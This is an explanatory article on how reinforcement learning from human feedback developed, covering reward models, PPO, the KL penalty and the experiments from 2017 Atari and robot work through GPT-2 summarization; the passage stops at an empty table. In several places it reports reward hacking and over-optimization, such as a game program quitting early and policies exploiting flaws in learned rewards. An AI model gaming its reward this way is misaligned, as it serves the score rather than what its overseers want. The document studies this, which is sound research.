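# How reinforcement learning from human feedback developed, from the 2017 game experiments to ChatGPT

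## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a machine learning model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. In June 2017, researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind published the version that today's practice directly builds on, which they tested on video games and simulated robots. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with the same basic method, and RLHF became known well outside the field.

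*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of the method to "preference-based reinforcement learning", which two groups introduced independently in 2011. The label RLHF appeared about a decade later. RLHF is now one of several stages in training language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it alongside training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check.

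### Rewards, and why a good answer has no formula

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Its policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat whose target is 70°F. The thermostat reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns 1 point when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first its policy is random, so the temperature swings wildly. After many trials it settles on something like "on below 70, off otherwise". A programmer has to write the reward, which takes one line for a thermostat, but doesn't have to write the policy.

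For most tasks people want done, nobody knows how to write a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function of those readings would only approximate how clean the table is. Training can then raise the reward without making the table cleaner, which is usually called reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a game-playing program that quit early to avoid losing points.

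Good text is also hard to define with a formula. Researchers on automatic summarization have long scored their systems with ROUGE, a family of formulas that count the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. If the human summary is "the drug did not reduce deaths", a system that writes "the drug did reduce deaths" has matched five words out of six. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) cites several earlier studies in which ROUGE scores tracked human judgment poorly. A reader would notice the missing "not" immediately but could not write a general formula for a good summary. RLHF relies on people's ability to recognize good work that they cannot specify and sometimes could not produce themselves.

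### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large text corpus, much of it web pages. Several of the steps below start from GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The training objective does not take into account what the person typing the prompt wants. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, says that GPT-3, if asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting how such a line would continue on a random web page. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 with RLHF, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

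The base model often has the relevant fact. Lambert gave a much later base model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued correctly with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained with RLHF and related methods, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT as the default model on the company's API (its paid interface for developers), similarly says that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone.

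### Example answers first

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), known as the InstructGPT paper, gave the pipeline its standard form. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers, people paid to write or compare outputs, write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in this case), and the base model trains further on those answers. The objective is still next-token prediction and only the text has changed, but the model now tends to answer a question instead of continuing the question's text.

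Adding more examples may not be enough. Stiennon and colleagues had two complaints about training by next-token prediction. It treats an invented fact the same as an unusual synonym, because both are just tokens that differ from the example, and it pushes the model toward every example in the set, including the poor ones. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), who trained GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser, also wrote in *WebGPT* that imitation alone "is unlikely to lead far beyond human performance".

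Training a program first on human examples and then on human judgments had already been tried in games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had their programs imitate human players before learning from people's comparisons of the programs' play.

### From comparisons to a score

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt and a labeler says which are better. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. Ranking more answers at a time gives more comparisons for each prompt the labeler reads. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers four to nine answers at a time, and a full ranking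 gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

These judgments are far too few to train on directly. In each of their main runs, Ziegler and colleagues had the policy write 2 million answers, with between 5,000 and 60,000 human comparisons to guide it. So a network called the reward model scores answers in place of the labelers. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with the last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number r instead of next-token probabilities.

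Nobody tells the reward model what r should be for any answer. It learns from the comparisons through an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. When two answers have equal scores, the gap is 0 and labelers choose each half the time. They choose A 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that they choose A. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that chess ratings work the same way, because the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. One unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

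Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made more probable. For each pair, the loss, which training is meant to reduce, is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)). If the reward model already scores the preferred answer 2 higher than the other, the loss is 0.13 and little changes. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly raises its score relative to the other's.

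Some consequences of the formula are easy to miss:

- Only differences count. Adding 100 to every score alters no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues fixed it by shifting the scores until the labelers' own example answers averaged 0.
- All answers to a prompt sit on one scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. Real people need not be that orderly.
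- A gap near 0 can mean that everyone finds the two answers equally good, or that half the labelers strongly favor each. The score cannot tell these apart.

People also make mistakes, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of responses were random. Under that assumption, the predicted probability for a gap of 2 falls from 88% to 84%, and it never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

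### Training against the score

In the third stage, the language model becomes a policy in the reinforcement learning sense. The situation is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. The interaction is much simpler than in a video game. In the setup Ouyang and colleagues describe, the policy receives one prompt, writes one answer, and gets one score from the reward model, and then the episode ends. This stage needs prompts but no new human labels.

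Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017, updates the policy. The policy writes a batch of answers, and the reward model scores each finished answer. A single final score does not show which tokens earned it, so another network, the value function, estimates the final score from the text so far. PPO raises a token's probability when the result is better than the estimate and lowers it when the result is worse. It also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a small fraction on any one batch, which helps keep a single lucky batch from ruining the policy.

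That cap only restrains each update. Thousands of small updates can still carry the policy a long way, and the reward model is reliable only for text resembling what labelers have compared. Push far enough and the score keeps climbing while the answers get worse by human judgment, which is called over-optimization. The protection against it is a charge for distance from the starting model, the KL penalty. PPO maximizes not the bare score but

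R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt and y the answer. The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score and pushes the policy toward answers that labelers would choose. In the second, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes y, and π_start(y|x) is the probability that the model from before reinforcement learning would have written it. If the two are equal, the logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. The penalty grows as the policy becomes more likely than the starting model to write the answer, and the coefficient β scales it. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

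Suppose β is 0.1. A plain answer scores 1.0 and is exactly as probable as it was at the start, so it has no penalty and its net score is 1.0. An odd answer full of phrases that the reward model happens to overrate scores 2.0, but the policy has made it a million times more probable than it was at the start. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the penalty is 1.38 and the odd answer's net score is 0.62, lower than the plain answer's. If β is 0.02 instead, the penalty falls to 0.28 and the odd answer's net score rises to 1.72, so training favors it. Making a 50-token answer a million times more probable takes only a 1.3-fold increase per token.

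According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single type of output and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. In one set of experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, labelers judged only the style of a passage, and the penalty kept the passage coherent and on topic by keeping the policy close to the starting model. Staying close to the starting model also limits how much training can improve a weak one.

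The cycle can then be repeated, and projects have differed on when to gather comparisons. With one-off collection, all the comparisons are of outputs from the starting model. With batched collection, researchers gather a large set, train on it, and gather the next set using the new policy. With online collection, they keep gathering comparisons while the policy trains, as in the 2017 experiments. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used many rounds of comparisons and retraining in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) reported "several iterations" of ranking and PPO, and added conversations to the InstructGPT data.

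### The chain from 2017 to 2022

| Date | Step | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues: Atari games and simulated robots | None |
| November 2018 | Ibarz and colleagues: Atari games, starting from human play | None |
| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues: continuing text in a given style; summaries | GPT-2, 774 million parameters |
| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues: summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-3-style models, 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
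| September 2021 | Wu and colleagues: summaries of whole novels | GPT-3 family, up to 175 billion |
| December 2021 | Nakano and colleagues: answering questions with a web browser | GPT-3, 760 million, 13 and 175 billion |
| January 2022 | OpenAI: InstructGPT becomes the default on the API | GPT-3 |
| March 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues: the InstructGPT paper | GPT-3, 1.3, 6 and 175 billion |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI: ChatGPT | A GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022 |

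The first and last rows are nearly five and a half years apart, although much of the technique already existed at the start. The comparison model dates from 1952 and PPO from 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues credit the KL constraint to work by Jaques and colleagues from 2017 and 2019.

One explanation for the delay is that early models weren't capable enough. If RLHF mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, it could do little with a network from 2017 or 2018 and needed a model like GPT-3. In that case, applying an old recipe to a new base model should give much better results with no other change. A second explanation is that laboratories had to learn how to hire labelers, instruct them and check their work, and until they did, they trained policies on the wrong judgments. Better labels should then have helped even at a fixed model size. A third is that ideas were missing, perhaps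 less in the mathematics than in choosing what to apply RLHF to, such as whatever instructions customers typed instead of a single task like summarization.

The dates alone can't show which explanation is right, because the steps tended to change several things at once. Between 2019 and 2020, the largest model grew almost ninefold, and Stiennon and colleagues also switched from online to batched data collection and supervised their labelers much more closely. Telling the explanations apart requires the experiments within each project, where researchers varied one factor and held another constant.

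## What did the 2017 and 2018 experiments in games and simulated robots show?

By June 2017, researchers had been training programs on people's judgments for at least nine years, mostly on small problems. Christiano and colleagues took their basic approach from that work and scaled it up to deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network chooses the actions and needs millions of steps of practice.

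### Earlier methods, and what they could handle

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had people watch a program play Tetris and signal approval or disapproval of its moves. A linear model learned to predict the signal from how each move changed features of the board, and the program then picked the move with the highest predicted approval. By its third game it cleared 66 lines on average, while the self-taught programs in the comparison were still clearing between 0 and 5. But its best performance was far below that of the best self-taught program, a genetic algorithm that averaged 586,103 lines after 3,000 games.

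TAMER takes only the next signal into account, so the trainer has to consider a move's later consequences before approving of it, while keeping up with the moves. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone reported that people can't label moves one by one when there are several a second, and a program playing Atari in the 2017 setup acts 15 times a second. A few months later, *Deep TAMER* (2017) applied approval signals to the Atari game Bowling. Nine people each spent 15 minutes teaching a program to play, and every program ended up scoring at least as well as its trainer.

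Other researchers asked for comparisons instead. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, tested the idea on one robot in a maze and on two robots that interacted. In *APRIL* (2012), the same three researchers had the program show a complete run, and an expert then judged whether it was better than the best run so far. They described each run by the share of time it spent in each of a set of states. The program learned a weight for each share, and the weighted sum was the run's value. They tested the method on driving a car up a hill it was too weak to climb directly and on choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. After about 15 rankings, the method did as well as one that had started from an expert's demonstration. But the rankings came from a formula, not a human expert. In the cancer problem, it ranked treatments by the sum of tumor size and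 toxicity they left, with the lowest sum best. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour and colleagues tried the approach with a human expert and a real robot, the small e-puck.

Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used short clips instead of complete runs because they expected people to find clips easier to judge. They also had the program choose its questions. One strategy was to ask about situations where two policies that fit the answers so far would behave very differently. Another was to ask whatever would change the program's estimates most. On the hill-climbing car, this second strategy reached a level with 50 questions that took more than 500 random questions to match. The four test problems were again small, with hand-designed features and policies of 12 to 100 parameters, and an automated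 expert answered every question.

Christiano and colleagues say that they follow "the same basic approach" as Akrour's group and gather comparisons much as Wilson's did, but they stress that their tasks were more complex. They describe the earlier problems as having four degrees of freedom and a reward that is linear in hand-coded features, although APRIL's features actually came from automatic clustering of sensor data. Their own simulated robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and their Atari programs received only the pixels on the screen. The loop of comparing, fitting a reward and training on it was already at least five years old in 2017.

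### How the 2017 algorithm worked

Deep reinforcement learning needs so much experience that having people judge all of it was impractical. Each Atari run lasted 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps a second. Paying someone the US minimum wage to watch all of it would have cost roughly $6,700 per run. Christiano and colleagues instead collected 5,500 comparisons for each game, which covered about five hours of play, or 0.6% of the total. The reward model, which they call a reward predictor, scored the rest.

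Three processes ran at the same time, without waiting for each other. The policy played, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to collect more predicted reward. This algorithm was trust region policy optimization for the robots and advantage actor-critic for Atari. The system cut pairs of clips from the policy's play and sent them to a person, who could choose either clip, call it a tie, or answer "can't tell". The reward predictor trained on the answers as they came in, and its latest version supplied the reward for the policy.

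A clip lasted between 1 and 2 seconds. In Atari that was 25 steps, and the predictor had to assign a reward to each of them even though the person had only judged the clip as a whole. It did so by adding up the rewards within each clip:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(Σ r̂(clip 1) − Σ r̂(clip 2))

Here r̂ is the predicted reward at one step, Σ adds it up over the clip, and σ is the same function as in the comparison model for text. Suppose a labeler prefers a Pong clip in which the program wins a point. The labeler's answer doesn't show which of the 25 steps made the clip better. But over hundreds of comparisons, the preferred clips have little in common except a ball getting past the opponent's paddle, so the predictor fits the answers best by assigning high reward there. The policy then receives a reward at every step of play, which is much easier to learn from than a single judgment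 of a whole game.

The predictor learned more from each clip when clips were longer, but less from each frame. People needed a moment to understand any clip, however short. Christiano and colleagues therefore aimed for the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length. By using short clips instead of the complete runs that Akrour's group had used, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human time.

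The reward predictor was an ensemble, usually of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The system averaged their normalized outputs. It also drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. A person's answer will probably teach the networks little if all three give the left clip a 90% chance of being preferred, but much more if they give it 90%, 50% and 10%. On some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random, and Ibarz and colleagues dropped the method in 2018 after finding no gain from it. They kept the assumption that 10% of answers were random, which guarded against labeling mistakes.

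Christiano and colleagues also had to remove clues about the task from the environments, so that the comparisons would be the only guidance about what to do. They covered the score on the Atari screen with a black patch and withheld the signals that a life or a game had ended. They also rewrote the robot tasks so that a fall no longer ended the episode.

### Simulated robots, Atari games and a backflip

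Most of the test tasks had a true reward that the researchers could hide from the policy during training and use afterwards to grade it. They also used this reward to create synthetic labels, which always favor the clip with more true reward. If training works with synthetic labels but fails with human ones, the human judgments are a likely cause. A failure with both kinds of labels has some other cause.

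On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right, policies trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, though their results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward also rewarded behavior that usually leads to success, so the policy got useful feedback earlier. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the Ant task, however, which used a four-legged robot, human comparisons did clearly better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

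These rewards were fairly easy to learn. All of them were quadratic functions of quantities such as position and speed, and Christiano and colleagues note that a simpler method would have been enough for these tasks alone.

The Atari games were harder, and results there were mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the programs improved substantially on most of the seven games, but they didn't consistently match programs trained on the true score. Programs trained on synthetic labels matched or came close to true-score training on BeamRider and Pong with only 3,300 comparisons. They learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert but eventually came close, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached that level. Programs trained on human labels usually did as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often did about as well as those trained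 on 40% fewer synthetic labels.

On Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the color of its blocks, the program trained on human labels failed to get past the first level. Synthetic labels eventually worked there, so the human judgments were probably the problem. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. On the racing game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the true score. The game awards points for overtaking, which a program acting at random almost never does, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from at first, but labelers gave credit for any progress toward passing a car.

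A gap on any one game could be partly luck, because each curve for human labels is a single run, whereas the results for synthetic labels average five runs on the robots and three on Atari. On two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers did the labeling because time was short. The broad result, that a few hours of comparisons can replace a reward function on many of these tasks, is based on 15 tasks and is much better supported than the explanation for Qbert or Enduro.

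The researchers also taught behaviors that had no reward function, which was closer to the method's intended use. After 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, the one-legged robot could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the program to stay level with other cars for much of the time instead of passing them, although changes of scenery disrupted this. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, and the evidence for the results is a set of videos because there was no true reward to measure them against.

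Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of training on Atari cost about $25 in rented computing. Five thousand labels took about five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost nearly as much. The $36 covers only wages, not recruiting labelers, writing instructions or checking answers. Even so, the price of labels did not hold the method back in 2017 for tasks that a stranger could judge in a few seconds.

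### Adding human play in 2018

Comparisons can only teach a policy to favor some things it already does over others. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and traps, random play almost never earns a point, so two clips of it usually give a person no reason to prefer either. Comparisons also carry little information, which Ibarz and colleagues estimated at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

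To address this, the researchers started with recordings of a human player. An expert game tester played 3 to 9 episodes of each game, or 12 to 84 minutes at 15 steps a second. The researchers first trained the policy to imitate these recordings, then kept them in its training data when it began learning from comparisons. In some runs, they also generated comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the tester with clips of the early policy and marking the tester's as better.

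The 2018 experiments covered nine games, six from the 2017 paper and three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) in which rewards are hard to find by chance. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, most of them synthetic. Programs trained on comparisons alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, but programs that also had recordings of human play did. On Qbert, programs did better with about 1,100 comparisons plus the recordings than with 6,800 comparisons alone. Across the games, adding recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

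Combining the recordings with comparisons also worked better than imitation alone in most games. Ibarz and colleagues report this for seven of nine games in their abstract, but for every game except Private Eye in their results. In Private Eye, comparisons made performance much worse unless the automatic ones were included.

The average scores below come from runs that used the full schedule of synthetic labels and the automatic comparisons. The last column gives scores for the same kind of program trained on the recordings and the game's true score.

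| Game | Human game tester | Recordings and comparisons | Recordings and true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

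Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play on Pong and Enduro, but the claim is weaker than it sounds because their human tester lost at Pong by an average of 8 points. Their table also shows the program above the tester on Breakout, though they don't count that game as superhuman. On the other six games the program scored below the tester, and on Montezuma's Revenge it reached less than a tenth of the tester's score. Training on the true score worked better than training on comparisons in seven of the nine games, though it had the advantage of a reward at every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1% of the play.

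In the 2018 runs with human labelers, performance suffered when the labelers judged play differently from the game's score. Human labels did better than synthetic ones only on Beamrider, and clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeler marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeler cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the program could at times get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit on the restart. In the 2017 paper, this kind of mismatch had mostly helped, as on Enduro, where labelers rewarded what looked like progress instead of what the game counted. Labelers in the 2018 runs also made random errors on 5 to 10% of comparisons, which had little effect on most games but badly hurt performance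 on Montezuma's Revenge.

These results give some early support to the view that labeling limited the method. The reward model learned what people rewarded, including their misguided attempts to help, and no change to the algorithm would have corrected that.

Better labels did not fully solve the problem. In a separate test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and trained a new policy against it from scratch. This did not help significantly on any game, even though a finished reward model should be easier to learn from than one that is still improving. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the results were much worse, with the predicted reward rising dramatically while the true score collapsed. Careless labelers can't explain this over-optimization, because the reward models were trained on synthetic labels. Each came from the best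 of several runs on a game, and only the experiments with synthetic labels had several runs.

The reward models had not learned to distinguish some outcomes well. A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much, so comparing a gain of 10 with one of 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. The models were also less accurate over a second or two of play than over longer stretches, which allowed exploits that depended on badly timed rewards. When labeling continued during training, new comparisons corrected such exploits once they became common in the policy's play, and Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in performance. A 2017 test that used only labels from the start of training had run into similar problems.

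### Starting from random weights

The programs learned almost everything they could do during the experiments. In 2017, a quarter of the comparisons in the robot tasks (175 of 700) and the first 500 for each Atari game used clips from a policy with random weights. People were therefore comparing clips of aimless movement, and the reward model also started with random weights. Recordings of human play gave the 2018 policies a better start, but only for the game in the recording.

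Ibarz and colleagues point out that the policy and the reward model both "need to learn vision from scratch" and probably end up with much of the same knowledge. When they tried to have the two networks share weights, training became unstable. They also gave the reward model parts of a network already trained to classify small photographs, which slightly reduced the number of comparisons it needed on a few games. So the idea of starting from a pretrained network was available in 2018, but they lacked one that had learned much about the task. Learning to classify everyday photographs does little to help a program learn to climb ladders and avoid skulls in a game.

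The programs also could not use language. The 2017 labelers received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and a short guide to good and bad play. They were told that the goal in one version of Enduro was to stay even with the other cars, but the program had to infer this from about 1,300 choices between clips. The same one-legged robot needed 700 comparisons to learn to hop and a separate set of 900 to learn to backflip.

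That was practical for a backflip, because some of a simple robot's random movements look slightly more like a flip than others. It would probably not have worked for writing. A language model with random weights produces random tokens, so a labeler comparing two of its summaries would have no basis for choosing one, just as with two clips of Montezuma's Revenge in which nothing happens.

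## Why did the first language-model experiments end in copying?

Researchers who worked on text avoided the problem of random weights by first training a network to predict the next word of translations, summaries or conversations that people had written. They started reinforcement learning once the network could produce passable sentences. But they lacked a good reward, and for several years most of them calculated the reward with a formula.

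### Automatic scores as rewards

The usual reward was BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summarization. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human translator's version. Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a summarizer on ROUGE in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues later quoted their conclusion that optimizing for such a score alone can make a model worse.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) measured how poorly ROUGE scores matched human ratings. It used an existing set of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles, with every summary rated for quality by five people. ROUGE ranks whole systems fairly well, because its errors on single summaries average out over many articles. But reinforcement learning rewards one summary at a time, and at that level the correlation between ROUGE and the human ratings was only 0.26 to 0.29,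 where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. About six in ten of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were not good according to the raters.

### Small sets of human ratings

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, added noise to automatic scores to imitate human raters, and their translation system still improved. Real ratings were harder to use. A project on translated product titles for an e-commerce site had disappointing results with 148,000 star ratings from users. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that those ratings were unreliable, so they tried again with students who knew both German and English. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale,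 and another 14 compared the same translations in pairs.

A reward model trained on the five-point ratings raised the system's BLEU score on TED talks from 27.0 to 28.1. One trained on the comparisons raised it to 27.8, and training directly on the 800 rated translations, without a reward model, raised it to 27.5. These gains are small compared with the improvement to 32.5 from rewards computed from human translations. The reward models also needed 90,000 automatically scored translations as extra training data to keep them from overfitting. Because Kreutzer and colleagues measured success with automatic scores, the experiment doesn't show that readers would have preferred the new translations.

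Böhm and colleagues turned the human ratings of the 2,500 summaries into pairs and fitted a reward model to them with the same comparison formula that Christiano and colleagues had used. The model used BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, to encode each text, and BERT's weights stayed fixed. The reward model's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with human ratings. Böhm and colleagues used it to train a summarizer that picks whole sentences from an article, and five readers gave the results an average of 2.52 out of 3. A rival system trained on ROUGE had higher ROUGE scores, but the readers gave it an average of only 1.66. The test covered just 30 articles, and the new summarizer also received a hand-set bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences.

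They also tried the reward on a system that rephrases the sentences it picks. Replacing ROUGE with the learned reward raised its average rating from 1.75 to 2.20. Plain extracts had scored higher, at 2.52, but different readers had rated them on different articles. Rephrasing sometimes made a summary false. One article reported that the boxer Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent, Mayweather, turned up late for a workout. In the summary, Mayweather made the promise.

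### Staying close to the starting model

An imperfect reward is more dangerous when training can overwrite everything the model has learned from human text. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) pointed out that earlier work on translation had allowed this, so they kept a fixed copy of the starting model and added the KL penalty that later projects adopted.

They tested it on melodies. A small network learned to predict the next note from 30,000 songs, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it for following rules from a textbook on composition. Before the reinforcement learning, 63% of its notes were in stretches that repeated one note too often, and afterwards almost none were. Listeners clearly preferred the new melodies. They also trained a version on the rules alone, without the fixed copy, and the original model assigned its notes about the same probability as notes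 picked at random.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to chatbots. The researchers had a log of 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 bots. Users could vote on a bot's replies but rarely did, so the researchers mostly computed rewards from features of the conversation, such as how positive the user's messages were, how long the user kept talking, and whether the bot asked questions. Without the penalty, the bot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, in sentences such as "where did you say to me?" With it, the bot wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Raters gave it higher marks than the unpenalized bots, but rated its quality no better than that of the model it had started from.

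### GPT-2 and the best of four

By the summer of 2019, researchers had tried learned rewards, human ratings and the KL penalty on text, but mostly in separate projects and with models that wrote fairly poorly. Ziegler and colleagues combined the three in September 2019, starting from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. OpenAI had trained this base model on web pages, and it could already continue a paragraph plausibly.

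The reward model also started from GPT-2, so it could already process text before it was trained on human labels, whereas the Atari reward models had to learn to process images from their labels. Ziegler and colleagues also tried using a single network as both policy and reward model, as Ibarz and colleagues had, and it failed again. The policy's answers far outnumbered the human judgments, so the shared network could not be trained enough on the reward task without overfitting to those judgments.

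Labelers saw four outputs for each prompt and picked the best. The comparison formula extends to this case:

P(labeler picks answer b) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))

Here r_b is the reward model's score for answer b, and the denominator adds up the same quantity for all four answers. If one answer scores 1 and the others 0, the formula predicts that labelers will pick it 48% of the time and each of the others about 17% of the time. With only two answers, the formula becomes the one for pairs.

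The experiments covered four tasks. In two of them, the policy continued a short book excerpt with 24 tokens in a given style, either "positive and happy" or "vividly descriptive". In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail in up to 75 tokens.

### Style from 5,000 choices

The style tasks went well. Labelers preferred the continuations from models trained on 5,000 choices to those from the untuned model 88% of the time when the goal was cheerfulness and 86% of the time when it was description. In one excerpt, three people walk up to a counter in a police station where a constable is studying some papers. The untuned model had someone ask "can I help you?", while the model trained for cheerfulness had the constable smile and wave them in with twinkling eyes.

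More labels made little difference. Labelers chose models trained on 20,000 choices over those trained on 5,000 only 52% and 53% of the time. As a possible reason, Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier research in which a model trained only to predict text could learn to recognize sentiment from very few labeled examples. GPT-2's training text probably included plenty of cheerful and descriptive prose, so the labels only had to indicate which kind to write. This fits the view that RLHF brings out abilities a model gained in pretraining.

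Training on human choices also worked better than training on an automatic score. The researchers had trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to tell positive from negative and used its score as a reward. Labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human choices to the one trained on the classifier's score in 77% of cases. Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the classifier's score produced strings such as "instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated as 99.97% likely to be positive.

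In the human sentiment task, the penalty allowed the trained policy to diverge from the starting model by an average of 10, measured in natural logarithms. A typical continuation by the trained policy was therefore about 22,000 times as probable as it had been before training, or a factor of about 1.5 for each of its 24 tokens. That was enough to change the mood of a passage without destroying its grammar.

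In one run, a coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the model toward the text labelers would like least while keeping it fluent. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

### Summaries that copied

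Summarization took far more labels. The main models used 60,000 choices, which labelers made while the policy was training. Most runs began directly from GPT-2, without supervised fine-tuning on example summaries. For comparison, the researchers trained one model by supervised fine-tuning alone and another by supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF.

The table shows the share of texts for which labelers preferred the summary by the model trained with RLHF alone. Each figure is based on 1,024 texts, and three labelers voted on each text.

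| RLHF alone compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
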